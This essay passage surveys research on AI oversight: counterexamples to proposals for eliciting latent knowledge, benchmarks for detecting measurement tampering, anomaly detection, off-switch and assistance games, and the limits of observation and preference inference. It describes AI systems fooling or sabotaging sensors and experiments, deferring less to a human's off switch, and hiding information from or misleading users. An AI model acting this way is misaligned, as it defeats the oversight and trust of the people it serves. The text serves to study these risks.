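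The second camera still exposes some thefts that people would otherwise have missed. New instruments can also reveal facts that people could previously only infer. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus but nobody knowingly observed until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. People also have to be able to interpret an instrument's output. In another of their examples, an operator cannot make sense of the raw laser-scanner data that a drone's AI uses to judge shapes and distances.

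Some proposals try to distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator without adding sensors. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* covers about 90% of the 197 submissions to a contest and gives counterexamples to them. In the example for one prize-winning idea, a thief puts up the screen faster on every attempt, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "no" to "yes". Training could penalize a reporter for such jumps when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. However, the predictor might represent the world in something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning. The direct translator's answers would then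 have to jump too.

### Sensors withheld from the model

The owner could install extra sensors that the predictor never has to predict, and show their readings only to the people labeling the data. If a hidden microphone picks up the thief, the labelers can give the right label even when the camera footage looks normal.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* answers that training might produce a better human simulator, which predicts the readings of all the sensors and then works out what a person would conclude from them. The system might detect the hidden sensors or infer their positions from the owner's past behaviour. Even if it can't determine whether a sensor exists, it can predict what that sensor would show.

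Christiano and colleagues consider a similar approach in which a trusted person tampers with the vault and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The trusted person exploits number 9, and an observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer would contradict the trusted person's correct label. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 weaknesses would match the label, but it would still miss tampering based on physics that no human understands.

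A withheld sensor may be more useful as an alarm than as a source of labels. If the system chooses plans only by what the known sensors will show, it gains nothing by fooling the hidden one. A screen in front of the known camera should then make the two sensors' readings conflict. But a trick aimed at the known camera may fool the hidden sensor by accident, as a convincing fake diamond would fool any camera, so the hidden sensor should measure something else, such as weight. An outside thief may also have a reason to fool every sensor, including the hidden one.

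Adjusting designs until they pass can make an alarm less reliable. Suppose 20% of possible designs for the system protect the diamond, 70% tamper and set off the alarm, and 10% tamper without setting it off. A design that passes then has a 67% chance of being good (20 out of 30). Now suppose developers adjust every design that sets off the alarm until it passes. Half of these designs are fixed, and the other half still tamper but no longer set off the alarm. All designs now pass, but only 55% are good. If the developers had instead replaced each failed design with a new one from the same mix, the figure would have stayed at 67%.

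### Readings from hypothetical sensors

Another proposal replaces a fixed set of sensors with a model that can predict any sensor's reading from its description. The developers install sensors of random types in random places and train the model on their real readings. They can then use the model to predict what a thousand other sensors would show and check those predictions for signs of tampering.

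The Alignment Research Center's first objection is that every sensor described in the training data existed. If the model has learned that no sensor hangs above the pedestal, it may treat a request for that sensor's reading as evidence that something odd has happened to the data, and predict accordingly. It could instead predict as if the sensor existed, despite strong evidence that it doesn't, but its other predictions might then become strange.

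A system that looks for sensors and tampers with all of them would have tampered with the hypothetical sensor too if it had existed, so the falsified reading may be the correct prediction. The developers could install some of the sensors they ask about and compare the readings with the predictions, but they would then be relying again on real sensors that the system might defeat.

### Experiments to expose tampering

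The owner could also investigate afterwards. If all the readings suggest that the diamond is safe, a second AI could try to design an experiment that proves otherwise, perhaps by guiding the owner through building an X-ray machine.

The experiment fails if the system has also compromised the equipment that performs it or records the result. Evaluators could use the sensors and motors that the system depends on, since sabotaging them would limit its ability to act. But the system might have built other tools or copies of itself, or might accept the loss. It could also alter a video so that the picture looks harmless to people while the data still carries the information the system needs.

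Experiments can also create false evidence. An AI that gets credit for revealing tampering could tamper with an untouched vault during the experiment. To prevent this, the owner might treat the vault as suspicious only if an experiment reveals a problem in a few steps, because exposing existing tampering should take fewer steps than tampering from scratch.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a form of tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps to carry out and N steps to undo. Faking a problem in an untouched vault takes 200 steps. With N = 10, the tampering is simple and takes 200 steps, but exposing it takes only 10, so the test catches it. With N = 300, the tampering takes 3,100 steps and exposing it takes 300. This is more than the 200 steps for faking a problem, so the heavily compromised vault looks safer than the untouched one.

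A related idea is to interrupt or slightly change a plan to try to expose half-finished tampering. This can fail if the system first installs a device that cuts power to its motors if it departs from its next 50,000 planned actions. Any change to the plan then stops the system before it tampers with anything, so the interrupted plan looks harmless.

These arguments show that failures are possible, and the Alignment Research Center makes no claim about how likely they are. If they faced a powerful system today, Christiano and colleagues would still use an imperfect protection: training many different reporters, some on data withheld from the predictor, and treating a plan as dangerous if any reporter flagged tampering. They expect a bad reporter to fail by giving the reassuring answer a person would give, so a single warning deserves attention. As with other sensors, this protection is weaker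 if all the reporters learned from labels with the same blind spot.

### Testing tampering detectors

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault problem into an experiment. It defines measurement tampering as subverting several measurements at once to make a bad outcome look good. Each example in its four datasets has a text, several measurements and a true outcome. In a fake positive, every measurement indicates success but the true outcome is failure.

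| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Does a short program leave a diamond in the vault? | The vault's shine, hardness and printed description | A hard rock replaces the diamond, and altered code fakes the shine and the description |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in a story reach its profit target? | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The AI forges the website and the records |
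| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition, which would trigger three edits? | Whether the edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions trigger similar edits |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | The results of 5 to 10 tests | A function that should add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then tried to make it distinguish real successes from fake ones, using a trusted set of simple examples, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and an untrusted set without true labels.

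One technique uses disagreement between measurements. If the bank's website shows the profit but the transaction records do not, something like tampering has probably occurred. The researchers trained a probe to separate such inconsistent examples from the rest and tested whether it also recognized cases where every measurement was false. The table shows how well the model predicted whether all measurements would be positive (AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing) and how well the detectors worked.

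| Dataset | Prediction of the measurements | Detection of fake positives |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.93 | Four techniques beat the simple methods |
| Generated stories | 0.91 | The disagreement probe did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | 0.75 | The disagreement probe beat the simple methods but fell well short of a probe trained on the truth |
| Function correctness | 0.80 | No technique did better than the simple methods |

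The simple methods included training the model only on the trusted examples. On the stories, some methods trained on trusted examples ranked fake successes above real ones.

The failure on function correctness may be weak evidence about the detectors, because the model was also poor at judging whether programs were correct and so had little knowledge for them to find. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* notes that this dataset and the text dataset have another weakness, because failed tampering in them never leaves strong evidence behind. The disagreement probe learns from attempts that fool some measurements and not others, so it would have no such attempts to learn from if a single cause falsified every measurement at once. The researchers also used fixed examples, so no system was learning to evade the detectors.

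Later work looks for unusual processing inside a model. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used models' internal features to flag examples that differed from trusted ones. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task, and they think the approach may be suitable only for low-stakes uses. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead measures whether a model's output on a new example depends on its parameters in the same way as its outputs on trusted examples. A difference suggests that the model may have reached its answer in an abnormal way.

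An odd reading can also mean that the sensor is working and the world has changed. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses the causal relations between quantities to distinguish a faulty sensor from a real change. Suppose a thermometer in a cold store reads 20 degrees. If the ice beside it stays frozen, the thermometer is probably faulty, but if the ice melts, the cooling has probably failed. The same comparison could expose a false reading in the vault, unless the system has also falsified the other readings to match.

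## When more information makes the result worse

An added sensor may fail to help because a system has found a way to fool it, but even accurate information can do harm. Teachers who could see worked solutions made some of their students less accurate, and an auditing agent uncovered fewer hidden behaviours with some extra tools than without them. These failures don't contradict the rule that another observation never raises the error floor, because that rule describes an ideal predictor working alone. The rule's general form is a theorem about decisions, and each of the theorem's premises can fail in practice.

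### Blackwell's theorem

An experiment, in the statistician David Blackwell's sense, is any procedure whose result depends on the state, such as a blood test or a camera. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) calls one experiment more informative than another if it is at least as useful for every decision. This means that, whatever the available actions and their losses in each state, someone using the more informative experiment can match any average losses achievable with the other.

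Checking every possible decision would be impossible, but there is a simpler test. Let P₁(x | s) be the probability that the first experiment gives result x in state s, and P₂(y | s) the same for the second. The first is more informative if some fixed random procedure Q turns its results into those of the second:

P₂(y | s) = Σ P₁(x | s) Q(y | x) for every state s, summing over x.

Economists call Q a garbling because it only adds noise to a signal, and this noise must not depend on the state. For example, suppose one test for a disease is right for 90% of patients and another for 80%, whether the patients are ill or healthy. Reversing the first test's result at random in one case out of eight makes it right in 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 80% of cases. This matches the second test, so the first is more informative. A doctor who has the first test could add this noise and then follow the best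 rule for the second, so her own best rule must do at least as well.

The 1951 paper proves that this criterion is sufficient, and also necessary when there are only two states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) proves the equivalence in general. Many pairs of experiments cannot be ranked by this criterion. For example, it cannot rank a medical test that catches every ill patient but raises a false alarm for half of the healthy ones against a test that misses half of the ill but never raises a false alarm. Replacing one test with the other can therefore make some decisions worse, while having both results cannot.

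The theorem assumes that there is one decision-maker, that the information is free, that the decision-maker interprets it correctly, and that the prospect of someone looking changes nothing in the world.

### Two parties and an off switch

An off switch lets a person stop an AI assistant, but the assistant may know things that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, model this with an assistant and a human who share the same payoff but see different facts:

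1. Chance picks the state, and each player observes part of it.
2. The assistant carries out a planned action, switches itself off, or defers by waiting for the human.
3. If the assistant waits, the human either allows the action or switches the assistant off.

Waiting carries no penalty, so if the human knows everything that the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without lowering the payoff. However, telling the human more does not necessarily make the assistant defer more.

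In their example, the planned action is to run some code that deletes files. The human's operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely. The assistant sees only the type of code. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

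Suppose first that the human sees only the first digit of the version. On version 2.0, allowing the code is always right. On a version that begins with 1, the four possible payoffs average −0.75, so the human refuses. The assistant does best to wait with both types of code, which gives an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now let the human see the full version number. If the assistant still always waits, the human should refuse on 1.0, where the average is −2, and allow the code on 1.1, where it is +0.5. The expected payoff rises to (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 7/6. But the assistant can improve on this by running type A code without asking. When the human refused on both 1.0 and 1.1, waiting with type A code avoided a loss of 2 at the price of a gain of 1. The human now allows the code on 1.1, so waiting no longer prevents the loss and only gives up the gain on 1.0. If the assistant runs type A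 directly and waits with type B, the expected payoff is

(1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

Giving the human better information therefore raises the payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant defers in half of the cases instead of all of them.

Garber and colleagues show that making either player better informed never lowers the payoff when both play the best pair of policies, because they could ignore the new information. No such rule holds for deference. In another of their examples, the assistant defers less because it knows less itself. Letting the assistant send messages can also reduce deference. In one family of games, it always defers when it cannot send messages, rarely defers when it can choose between two messages, and can always defer again when it can choose among three.

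If the payoff includes everything the human cares about, less deference does no harm in this model. But the payoff may leave something out, and less deference then gives the human fewer chances to intervene. A developer who gives users more information to keep them in control would have to measure control separately from performance.

The payoff guarantee also requires the human to learn from the assistant's behaviour. In the file example, a request for permission reveals that the code is type B. Garber and colleagues consider a human who ignores such clues and judges only by the average payoff for what they can see. The payoffs are now as follows, again with six equally likely cases:

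| Situation | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If the human can tell only whether they are in situation 3, they allow the action in the other two situations, where the average is +0.25. The assistant then waits with type A and switches itself off with type B, for an expected payoff of (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. If the human can distinguish all three situations, they refuse in situation 2, where the average is −0.5. The assistant can no longer get the +2, so its best option is to wait every time, for an expected payoff of (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3. A human who understood that the assistant waits only with type A would have allowed the action in situation 2 and kept the payoff at 1/2.

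### A helpful assistant that hides information

In an earlier example, training on ratings taught an assistant to hide error messages because a clean log looked better. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) find that even an assistant that fully shares the user's goal must sometimes hide information.

In one example, a user asks an assistant to list the available versions of CUDA, the graphics toolkit, and then installs one. The assistant has information showing which versions are compatible with the user's other software, but it can influence the choice only by removing versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. If only one of four versions is compatible, a user who picks at random succeeds 25% of the time with the full list and every time with the shortened one.

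Whether this counts as reducing the user's information depends on what the user knows about the assistant. A user who doesn't know how the assistant chose the entries learns less from the shortened list than from the full one, but a user who knows the rule also learns which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, doesn't withhold information from a user who knows that policy. They also prove that the assistant never needs to hide individual facts if it knows nothing that the user doesn't, or if it can send any message without any drawback. In practice, messages take time to read and users can misunderstand them, so the assistant may still have some reason to hide facts.

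In a second, more troubling example, a user is choosing between two computers that are both built for ordinary processors. Later, the assistant will have to choose for the user between such a machine and one built for graphics chips. The assistant can learn which kind the user prefers by making one of the current options look like a graphics machine. This serves the user's goal, but it also misleads the user about the current choice. The user could state the preference instead, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make so many decisions that constant questions would be a burden.

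In a simulated choice among five products, the human and the assistant knew about different features. When the assistant had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. The best number of products to hide rose as the assistant knew more, but hiding too many wasted what the human knew. A person therefore cannot tell from a missing entry whether an assistant is filtering out bad options or covering up a failure.

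### Agents who know what the observer will see

The players in these games want the same thing, but economists have also studied principals, such as investors or voters, who rely on an agent with its own interests. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that observing the results of an agent's decisions helps the principal, but observing the decisions themselves can do harm.

Prat's main example fits a fund manager who decides whether to buy a share that is equally likely to rise or fall. Half of all managers are good, and no manager knows which kind they are. Each receives a private signal. If the share will rise, a good manager always gets the signal to buy. In every other case the signal is a coin flip. A manager who follows the signal is right with probability

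½ × (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) + ½ × ½ = 5/8.

The manager cares only about reputation, which is the probability the client assigns to the manager being good. If the client sees only whether the decision was right, a success raises this probability to 3/5 and a failure lowers it to 1/3, so the manager wants to be right and follows the signal.

Now suppose the client also sees the decision and expects the manager to follow the signal. The client's estimate is then:

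| Decision | Share rises | Share falls |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Don't buy | 0 | 1/2 |

Buying is never worse for the manager's reputation than not buying, and is sometimes better, so a manager with a signal not to buy will buy anyway. The client can no longer expect managers to follow their signals. In the best remaining outcome, every manager makes the same decision regardless of the signal and is right only half the time, so the client gets worse decisions and learns nothing about which managers are good.

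Revealing decisions is not always harmful. If good managers also recognized at least 75% of the shares that will fall, a signal not to buy would damage a manager's reputation less. Managers would then follow their signals even when the client could see their decisions, and the client would learn more about them. Letting the client see results also helps, because the risk of a visible failure deters managers from conforming. Prat therefore expects institutions to avoid revealing decisions before their consequences are visible. In Sweden, for instance, citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it.

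Such a policy is hard to maintain, because once the manager has decided, the client always gains from looking. Secrecy helps only because the manager believes, before deciding, that the client won't look.

Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, identifies another commitment problem. When a principal can learn about an agent's performance more easily, threats may become less credible. Suppose a worker values keeping a job at 10 and avoiding effort at 3, and effort reduces the chance of a poor result from 60% to 20%. If the employer dismisses everyone with a poor result, effort is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to the worker, so the worker makes it. But suppose the employer can easily find out which workers are capable, and prefers to keep the capable half whatever their results. For workers who don't know their own ability, effort is then worth only 2, so they stop making it, and the employer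 is worse off than if it couldn't investigate.

These findings depend on what the principal can promise. Prat's managers cannot sign contracts that reward particular outcomes. Prat cites earlier work by Bengt Holmström in which contracts can depend on whatever the principal observes, and more information never hurts. Developers of AI systems choose the training reward, so they may be closer to Holmström's case if they can measure outcomes. If evaluators instead reward the steps they expect a capable system to take, a model has a reason to take those steps even when its own evidence favors different ones.

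### Evidence that the reader misuses

Even a lone decision-maker whom nobody is trying to influence can lose from information by misinterpreting it. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives an example with a bet that wins 20 if a claim is true and loses 30 if it is false. The bet is worth taking only if the claim is more than 60% likely. The claim starts out 50% likely, so the right choice is to decline and get 0. A report then either disproves the claim or raises its probability to 56.25%, and the right choice is still to decline. Someone who overreacts to a favourable report and thinks the claim is 62.5% likely takes the bet, and loses 1.67 on average across both possible reports.

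Underreacting is safer because, in this setting, it never makes a report worse than no report, but it can make a detailed report worse than a rough one. Suppose a rough report disproves the claim a third of the time and otherwise raises its probability from 50% to 75%. Someone who moves only halfway believes 62.5%, takes the bet and earns 5 on average over all reports. A more detailed report splits the favourable cases equally between probabilities of 62.5% and 87.5%. The same person now believes 56.25% in the weaker cases, wrongly declines the bet in those cases, and earns only 4.58 on average. Whitmeyer proves that among rules that distort correct beliefs in a consistent way, only correct updating guarantees that more information never hurts and sometimes helps.

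Details can also make a choice harder. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a user picks one of two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. A short summary identifies the better setting, and the full manual also gives its value. The user makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value, following the same σ curve as the evaluators who compared software installations. With the summary, the better setting has an expected value of 4, so the user earns 4σ(4) = 3.93 on average. With the manual, the average is ½ × σ(1) + ½ × 7σ(7) = 3.86. The extra detail doesn't help because the same setting is better either way.

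The choice of material can greatly affect how accurately language models judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested language models as judges on seven public benchmarks, varying only what the judges saw. On one benchmark, showing three judges the source of a text raised their balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795 (chance is 0.5).

Other additions made judgments worse. When judges assessed news summaries, showing them a correct reference summary alongside the article erased 82% of the gain in precision that the article had provided. An article has many acceptable summaries, so a judge may mistake harmless differences from the reference for errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. Irrelevant documents also did harm: the share of errors that judges found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points when the true source was placed among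 ten of them. When judges saw only the most relevant 11% of the source, they found 98% as many errors as they did with the whole source.

Kumar and colleagues also let a language model revise its work using a judge's comments. When the judge had not seen the instructions that the answers had to follow, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any comments raised the share to 87%, and giving it a correct list of the failures raised it to 90%. The judge's comments made the answers worse because the model treated them as reliable. Only 32 of the 81 predictions that Kumar and colleagues tested met the numerical targets they had set in advance, so the measured effects are better supported than the theory behind them.

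Irrelevant context affects some judges more than others. *It's Not What the Image Shows* reports that it makes the verdicts of judges that handle images and text less stable. But in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), completely irrelevant material barely affected most of the judges deciding whether prompts and replies were safe. Relevant context consistently helped on one of that paper's two datasets and had no significant effect on the other. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that all the judges it compared did worse on longer texts, though longer texts may be harder to judge for other reasons.

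Reading also takes time, so a reviewer with fixed hours who spends longer on each case covers fewer cases. If a background document raises the share of errors found in each report from 60% to 80% but triples the time per report, the reviewer finds less than half as many errors per hour.

### When added information is safe to assume helpful

No separate test of usefulness is necessary to rule out harm if all of these conditions hold:

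- The new evidence comes on top of the old, or makes it possible to reconstruct the old.
- Whoever receives it interprets it correctly, which includes ignoring what is irrelevant.
- Obtaining and reading it takes nothing away from more valuable work.
- Nobody changes their behaviour because of it, or those who do share the same goal and all adjust in the best possible way.

A developer can check whether evaluators interpret the new material correctly, and have time to use it, by giving them cases with known answers, with and without that material, under the time limits they will face in practice. The developer will learn little from this test about how those being evaluated will react, because the cases are already fixed. An evaluator who reads an agent's full record may judge its past attempts more accurately, but if those verdicts guide training, the agent will adapt its later attempts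 to what the evaluator can see. To test for this, the developer would have to train one system with the added information and another without it, then compare their real results on a measure not used to train either.

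## What no added observation can reveal

A developer can give an evaluator more evidence, and the evaluator can interpret it perfectly, without either of them getting closer to the right answer. Sometimes a different instrument would solve the problem, and sometimes nothing would. The word "unobservable" covers three claims:

- The fact is hidden from the present sensors. Another instrument would reveal it, as a scale might reveal a fake diamond that fools a camera.
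- The fact is hidden from any affordable sensor. Some measurement would reveal it, but that measurement is too expensive, slow, imprecise or harmful to use.
- The fact is hidden from any observation at all.

A target is rarely hidden from every possible observation. If the state determines the target, a party that observed the whole state would have no observation gap about it, because no two states would look alike to that party. Such a target can be hidden from every observation only if some part of the state cannot be measured. Even a complete observation can leave a question open if the state does not determine the target or if nobody can compute it.

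### A sum that hides its parts

Suppose a patient's blood contains two drugs, and a daily test measures only their total. Call the starting amounts a and b. After each day, a fraction r of the first drug and a fraction q of the second remain, so the first three readings are

a + b, ra + qb and r²a + q²b.

| Starting amounts | Readings if both drugs halve each day | Readings if the second falls to a quarter instead |
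|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 10, 5, 2.5 | 10, 4, 1.75 |
| 8 and 2 | 10, 5, 2.5 | 10, 4.5, 2.125 |

If both drugs halve, the total halves too, whatever the mix, so the difference between a and b never affects a reading. If the second drug disappears faster, two readings are enough to find how much of the first drug each patient started with. Subtracting the first reading from four times the second gives 6 for one patient and 8 for the other.

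In control theory, the study of how to steer systems such as aircraft, a system is observable if its readings determine its starting state. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) gives a test for this. Each reading gets a row of numbers showing how much each unknown contributes to it. The rank is the number of rows left after removing any that are combinations of the others, and the system is observable if the rank equals the number of unknowns.

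| Daily decay | Row for the first reading | Row for the second reading | Rank | Observable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both to ½ | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | 1 | No |
| To ½ and to ¼ | (1, 1) | (½, ¼) | 2 | Yes |

In general, let C be the row of weights with which the sensor combines n quantities, and let the matrix A describe how the quantities change in one step. The rows to check are C, CA, CA², up to CAⁿ⁻¹. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, shows that the test can stop there because if the first n readings cannot separate two starting states, no later readings can. When both drugs halve, a year of daily tests would only add more multiples of (1, 1). Giving the patient a known extra dose would not help either, because it changes each reading by a known amount that the doctor can subtract.

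A test for the first drug alone would reveal the composition that the present sensor can't detect, because it adds the row (1, 0) and raises the rank to 2. *Dynamical compensation and structural identifiability* (2017) describes a real case, a classic model of blood sugar control with five unknown constants. The model has identifiability problems, but measuring insulin as well as glucose makes all five constants identifiable.

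Sometimes the same sensor is enough if it takes its readings at different times. Dahleh and colleagues give an example that works like a swinging pendulum. If the pendulum has a period of two seconds and a camera takes a picture every second, the position alternates between two opposite values, and the starting speed never affects the pictures. Taking a picture every half second reveals the speed.

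A system can pass the rank test even when its state can't be recovered in practice. If the two drugs fall to 50% and 49% of their amounts each day, the rank is 2, but the starting amount of the first drug is 100 times the difference between the second reading and 49% of the first reading. An error of 0.01 in the second reading then shifts the estimate by 1, compared with 0.04 when the second drug falls to a quarter each day. If no clinic can afford a test precise enough to keep this error small, no affordable sensor of this kind can reveal the composition.

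Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, calls the failure with equal rates structural and the failure with nearly equal rates practical. More or better data can fix a practical failure, but fixing a structural one requires a new kind of measurement or outside knowledge, such as how much of one drug the patient took. Attaching a neural network to the model does not remove a structural failure.

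Even then, the readings still determine the total. If the right treatment depends only on the total, the doctor has no observation gap.

### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose half of the patients who take a drug in a trial recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may help half of the patients and harm the other half.

| Explanation | Recover only with the drug | Recover only without it | Recover either way | Never recover |
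|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is affected | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Half are helped and half harmed | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Each patient either receives the drug or doesn't, so the trial records only one of the two outcomes needed to tell which column the patient belongs to. Adding patients makes the estimates of the two recovery rates more precise, but both rates are 50% under either explanation. Waiting doesn't help here, as it did with the shoppers' televisions, because no one ever observes the outcome of the treatment a patient did not receive.

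Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, discusses the same problem with two versions of a website and works out what such data can establish. If a share p of patients recover with the drug and a share q without it, the share harmed lies between

max(0, q − p) and min(q, 1 − p).

In the example, this is between 0% and 50%, and every value in the range fits the data. Facts about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose a blood marker divides them into two equal groups:

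| Recovery in the first group | Recovery in the second group | Share of all patients harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% with or without the drug | 10% with or without the drug | 0% to 10% |
| 80% with the drug, 20% without | 20% with the drug, 80% without | 30% to 50% |

Kallus proves that the range shrinks to a single value only if, in almost every group that the data can distinguish, the outcome of at least one of the two treatments is certain.

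Patients' own choices can also help. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) combine a trial with a survey of people who decide for themselves whether to take the drug. Suppose half of the people surveyed take it, half avoid it, and everyone recovers. In the trial, only half of the patients recover with the drug, and only half recover without it. The people who choose the drug already account for all the recoveries with it, so those who avoid it would not have recovered if they had taken it. Likewise, those who take it would not have recovered without it. Together, the trial and the survey show that the drug helps half of the patients and harms the other half.

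This inference assumes that a drug works equally well whether a patient chooses it or a trial assigns it, and that the survey and the trial cover the same population. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on the first assumption, because taking part in a study can change patients' expectations and their response.

A modified trial would avoid part of this problem. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, note that researchers can sometimes record which treatment patients would prefer. If they do so before randomizing treatment, the trial would show that patients who prefer the drug always recover with it and never without it. The original trial recorded only treatments and outcomes, so it could not separate the two explanations.

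No trial can directly measure how many patients would recover under one treatment but not the other. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) therefore distinguishes feasible trials from assumptions about such quantities. A common assumption is that the treatment harms nobody. In the half-and-half trial, where the recovery rates are equal, this implies that the treatment helps nobody either.

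Other assumptions let researchers estimate what would have happened to one individual under a different action. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) lists several. The simplest is that chance influences add the same amount to the outcome under either action. If a drug lowers average blood pressure from 140 to 130, a treated patient with a reading of 135 is 5 above the treated average. Under this assumption, the patient would also have been 5 above the untreated average without the drug, at 145. Instead of making this assumption, researchers can use a known simulator or observe the same case under both actions. For example, a patient with a chronic illness could take the drug one month and a placebo the next, if the illness stays stable and the first treatment has little effect on the second month.

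Whether the missing fact matters depends on the target. In an example from Mueller and Pearl, 49% of both men and women survive with a drug, and 21% of each survive without it. Combined with a survey of people's own choices, these rates imply that the drug saves 28% of women and kills none, but saves 49% of men and kills 21%. Mueller and Pearl argue that a man should take this risk into account. Dawid and Senn reply that a doctor who wants as many patients as possible to survive needs only the survival rates. Withholding the drug from men would cause 28 more deaths per 100 men, regardless of how many the drug saves and how many it kills.

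If the goal is to maximize survival, Dawid and Senn are right that the trial gives enough information to choose between treating all men and treating none. But a further observation could save more men. If doctors found a marker for the 21% whom the drug would kill, they could treat only the others, and survival among men would rise from 49% to 70%. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that Mueller and Pearl's conclusion doesn't require counterfactual reasoning, because an analysis based only on possible experiments reaches the same conclusion about harm from the same data.

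Dawid and Senn also doubt that there is always a fact about what would have happened. In their view, the idea of such a fact makes sense only if the present state of the world fully determines the future. If an unmeasured enzyme determines who recovers, current measurements miss the answer, but a blood test might reveal it in advance. If the outcome depends partly on pure chance, no examination of the patient can reveal both outcomes, and it is unclear whether the second outcome exists at all.

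### Wants that behaviour cannot separate from errors

An assistant that learns what people want by watching them has a similar problem. Suppose a person buys a lottery ticket every week.

| What the person may want | How the person may choose |
|---|---|
| The excitement of playing | Chooses the best way to get it |
| More money | Overestimates the chance of winning |
| To own no lottery tickets | Always picks the worst option |
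| Nothing in particular | Buys tickets out of habit |

All four rows are consistent with the purchases. If the person stopped buying tickets after learning the odds, they would seem likely to have misjudged the odds. But they might have a habit of buying tickets until somebody mentions the odds, and that habit is consistent with whatever they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this argument general. They describe a person's wants with a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation. A planner p, which includes all the person's skills and errors, turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The observer knows π and has to work out p and R. The argument has four steps:

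1. The evidence consists of behaviour alone. To be generous, the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.
2. The planner can be anything. For every reward function, there is then a planner that ignores it and always produces π, so the behaviour does not rule out any reward function.
3. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Any pair (p, R) that produces π contains a description of π, so it cannot be much simpler than π. A short program can turn π into a pair that explains nothing, such as a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what π does. Such pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
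4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complicated, because it has to describe human biases in detail.

The second step is a theorem with a one-line proof. The third measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program, and assumes a programming language in which the conversions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann label the fourth a conjecture. They cite as evidence a bias that lets irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of a person's errors would have to include many such details.

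However, the problem does not depend on the conjecture. An explanation that reverses both the wants and the planner, so that the person has the opposite wants and always acts against them, predicts the same behaviour and is almost equally complex. A preference for simplicity cannot separate the two explanations, and an assistant that chose the wrong one would try to bring about the opposite of what the person wants.

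One reply is that people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because some of them are views about what counts as reasonable. An AI system could use the same assumptions if its developers could write them down.

Researchers commonly assume that people choose better options more often, as evaluators do in the standard model of choice. This rules out someone who always picks the worst option. The assumption works if errors are random, but it treats a consistent error as a preference, so it implies that a lottery player values the tickets. Some researchers instead allow for particular biases, such as shortsighted planning, and infer the biases and preferences together. This can correct for a bias they thought to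 include.

Another approach is to ask people what they want. In this argument, an answer is more behaviour, and it reveals a want only if people know what they want and report it honestly. That assumption is often reasonable, and usually weaker than assuming that all their choices are sensible. But people who misjudge the odds may also be wrong about why they play.

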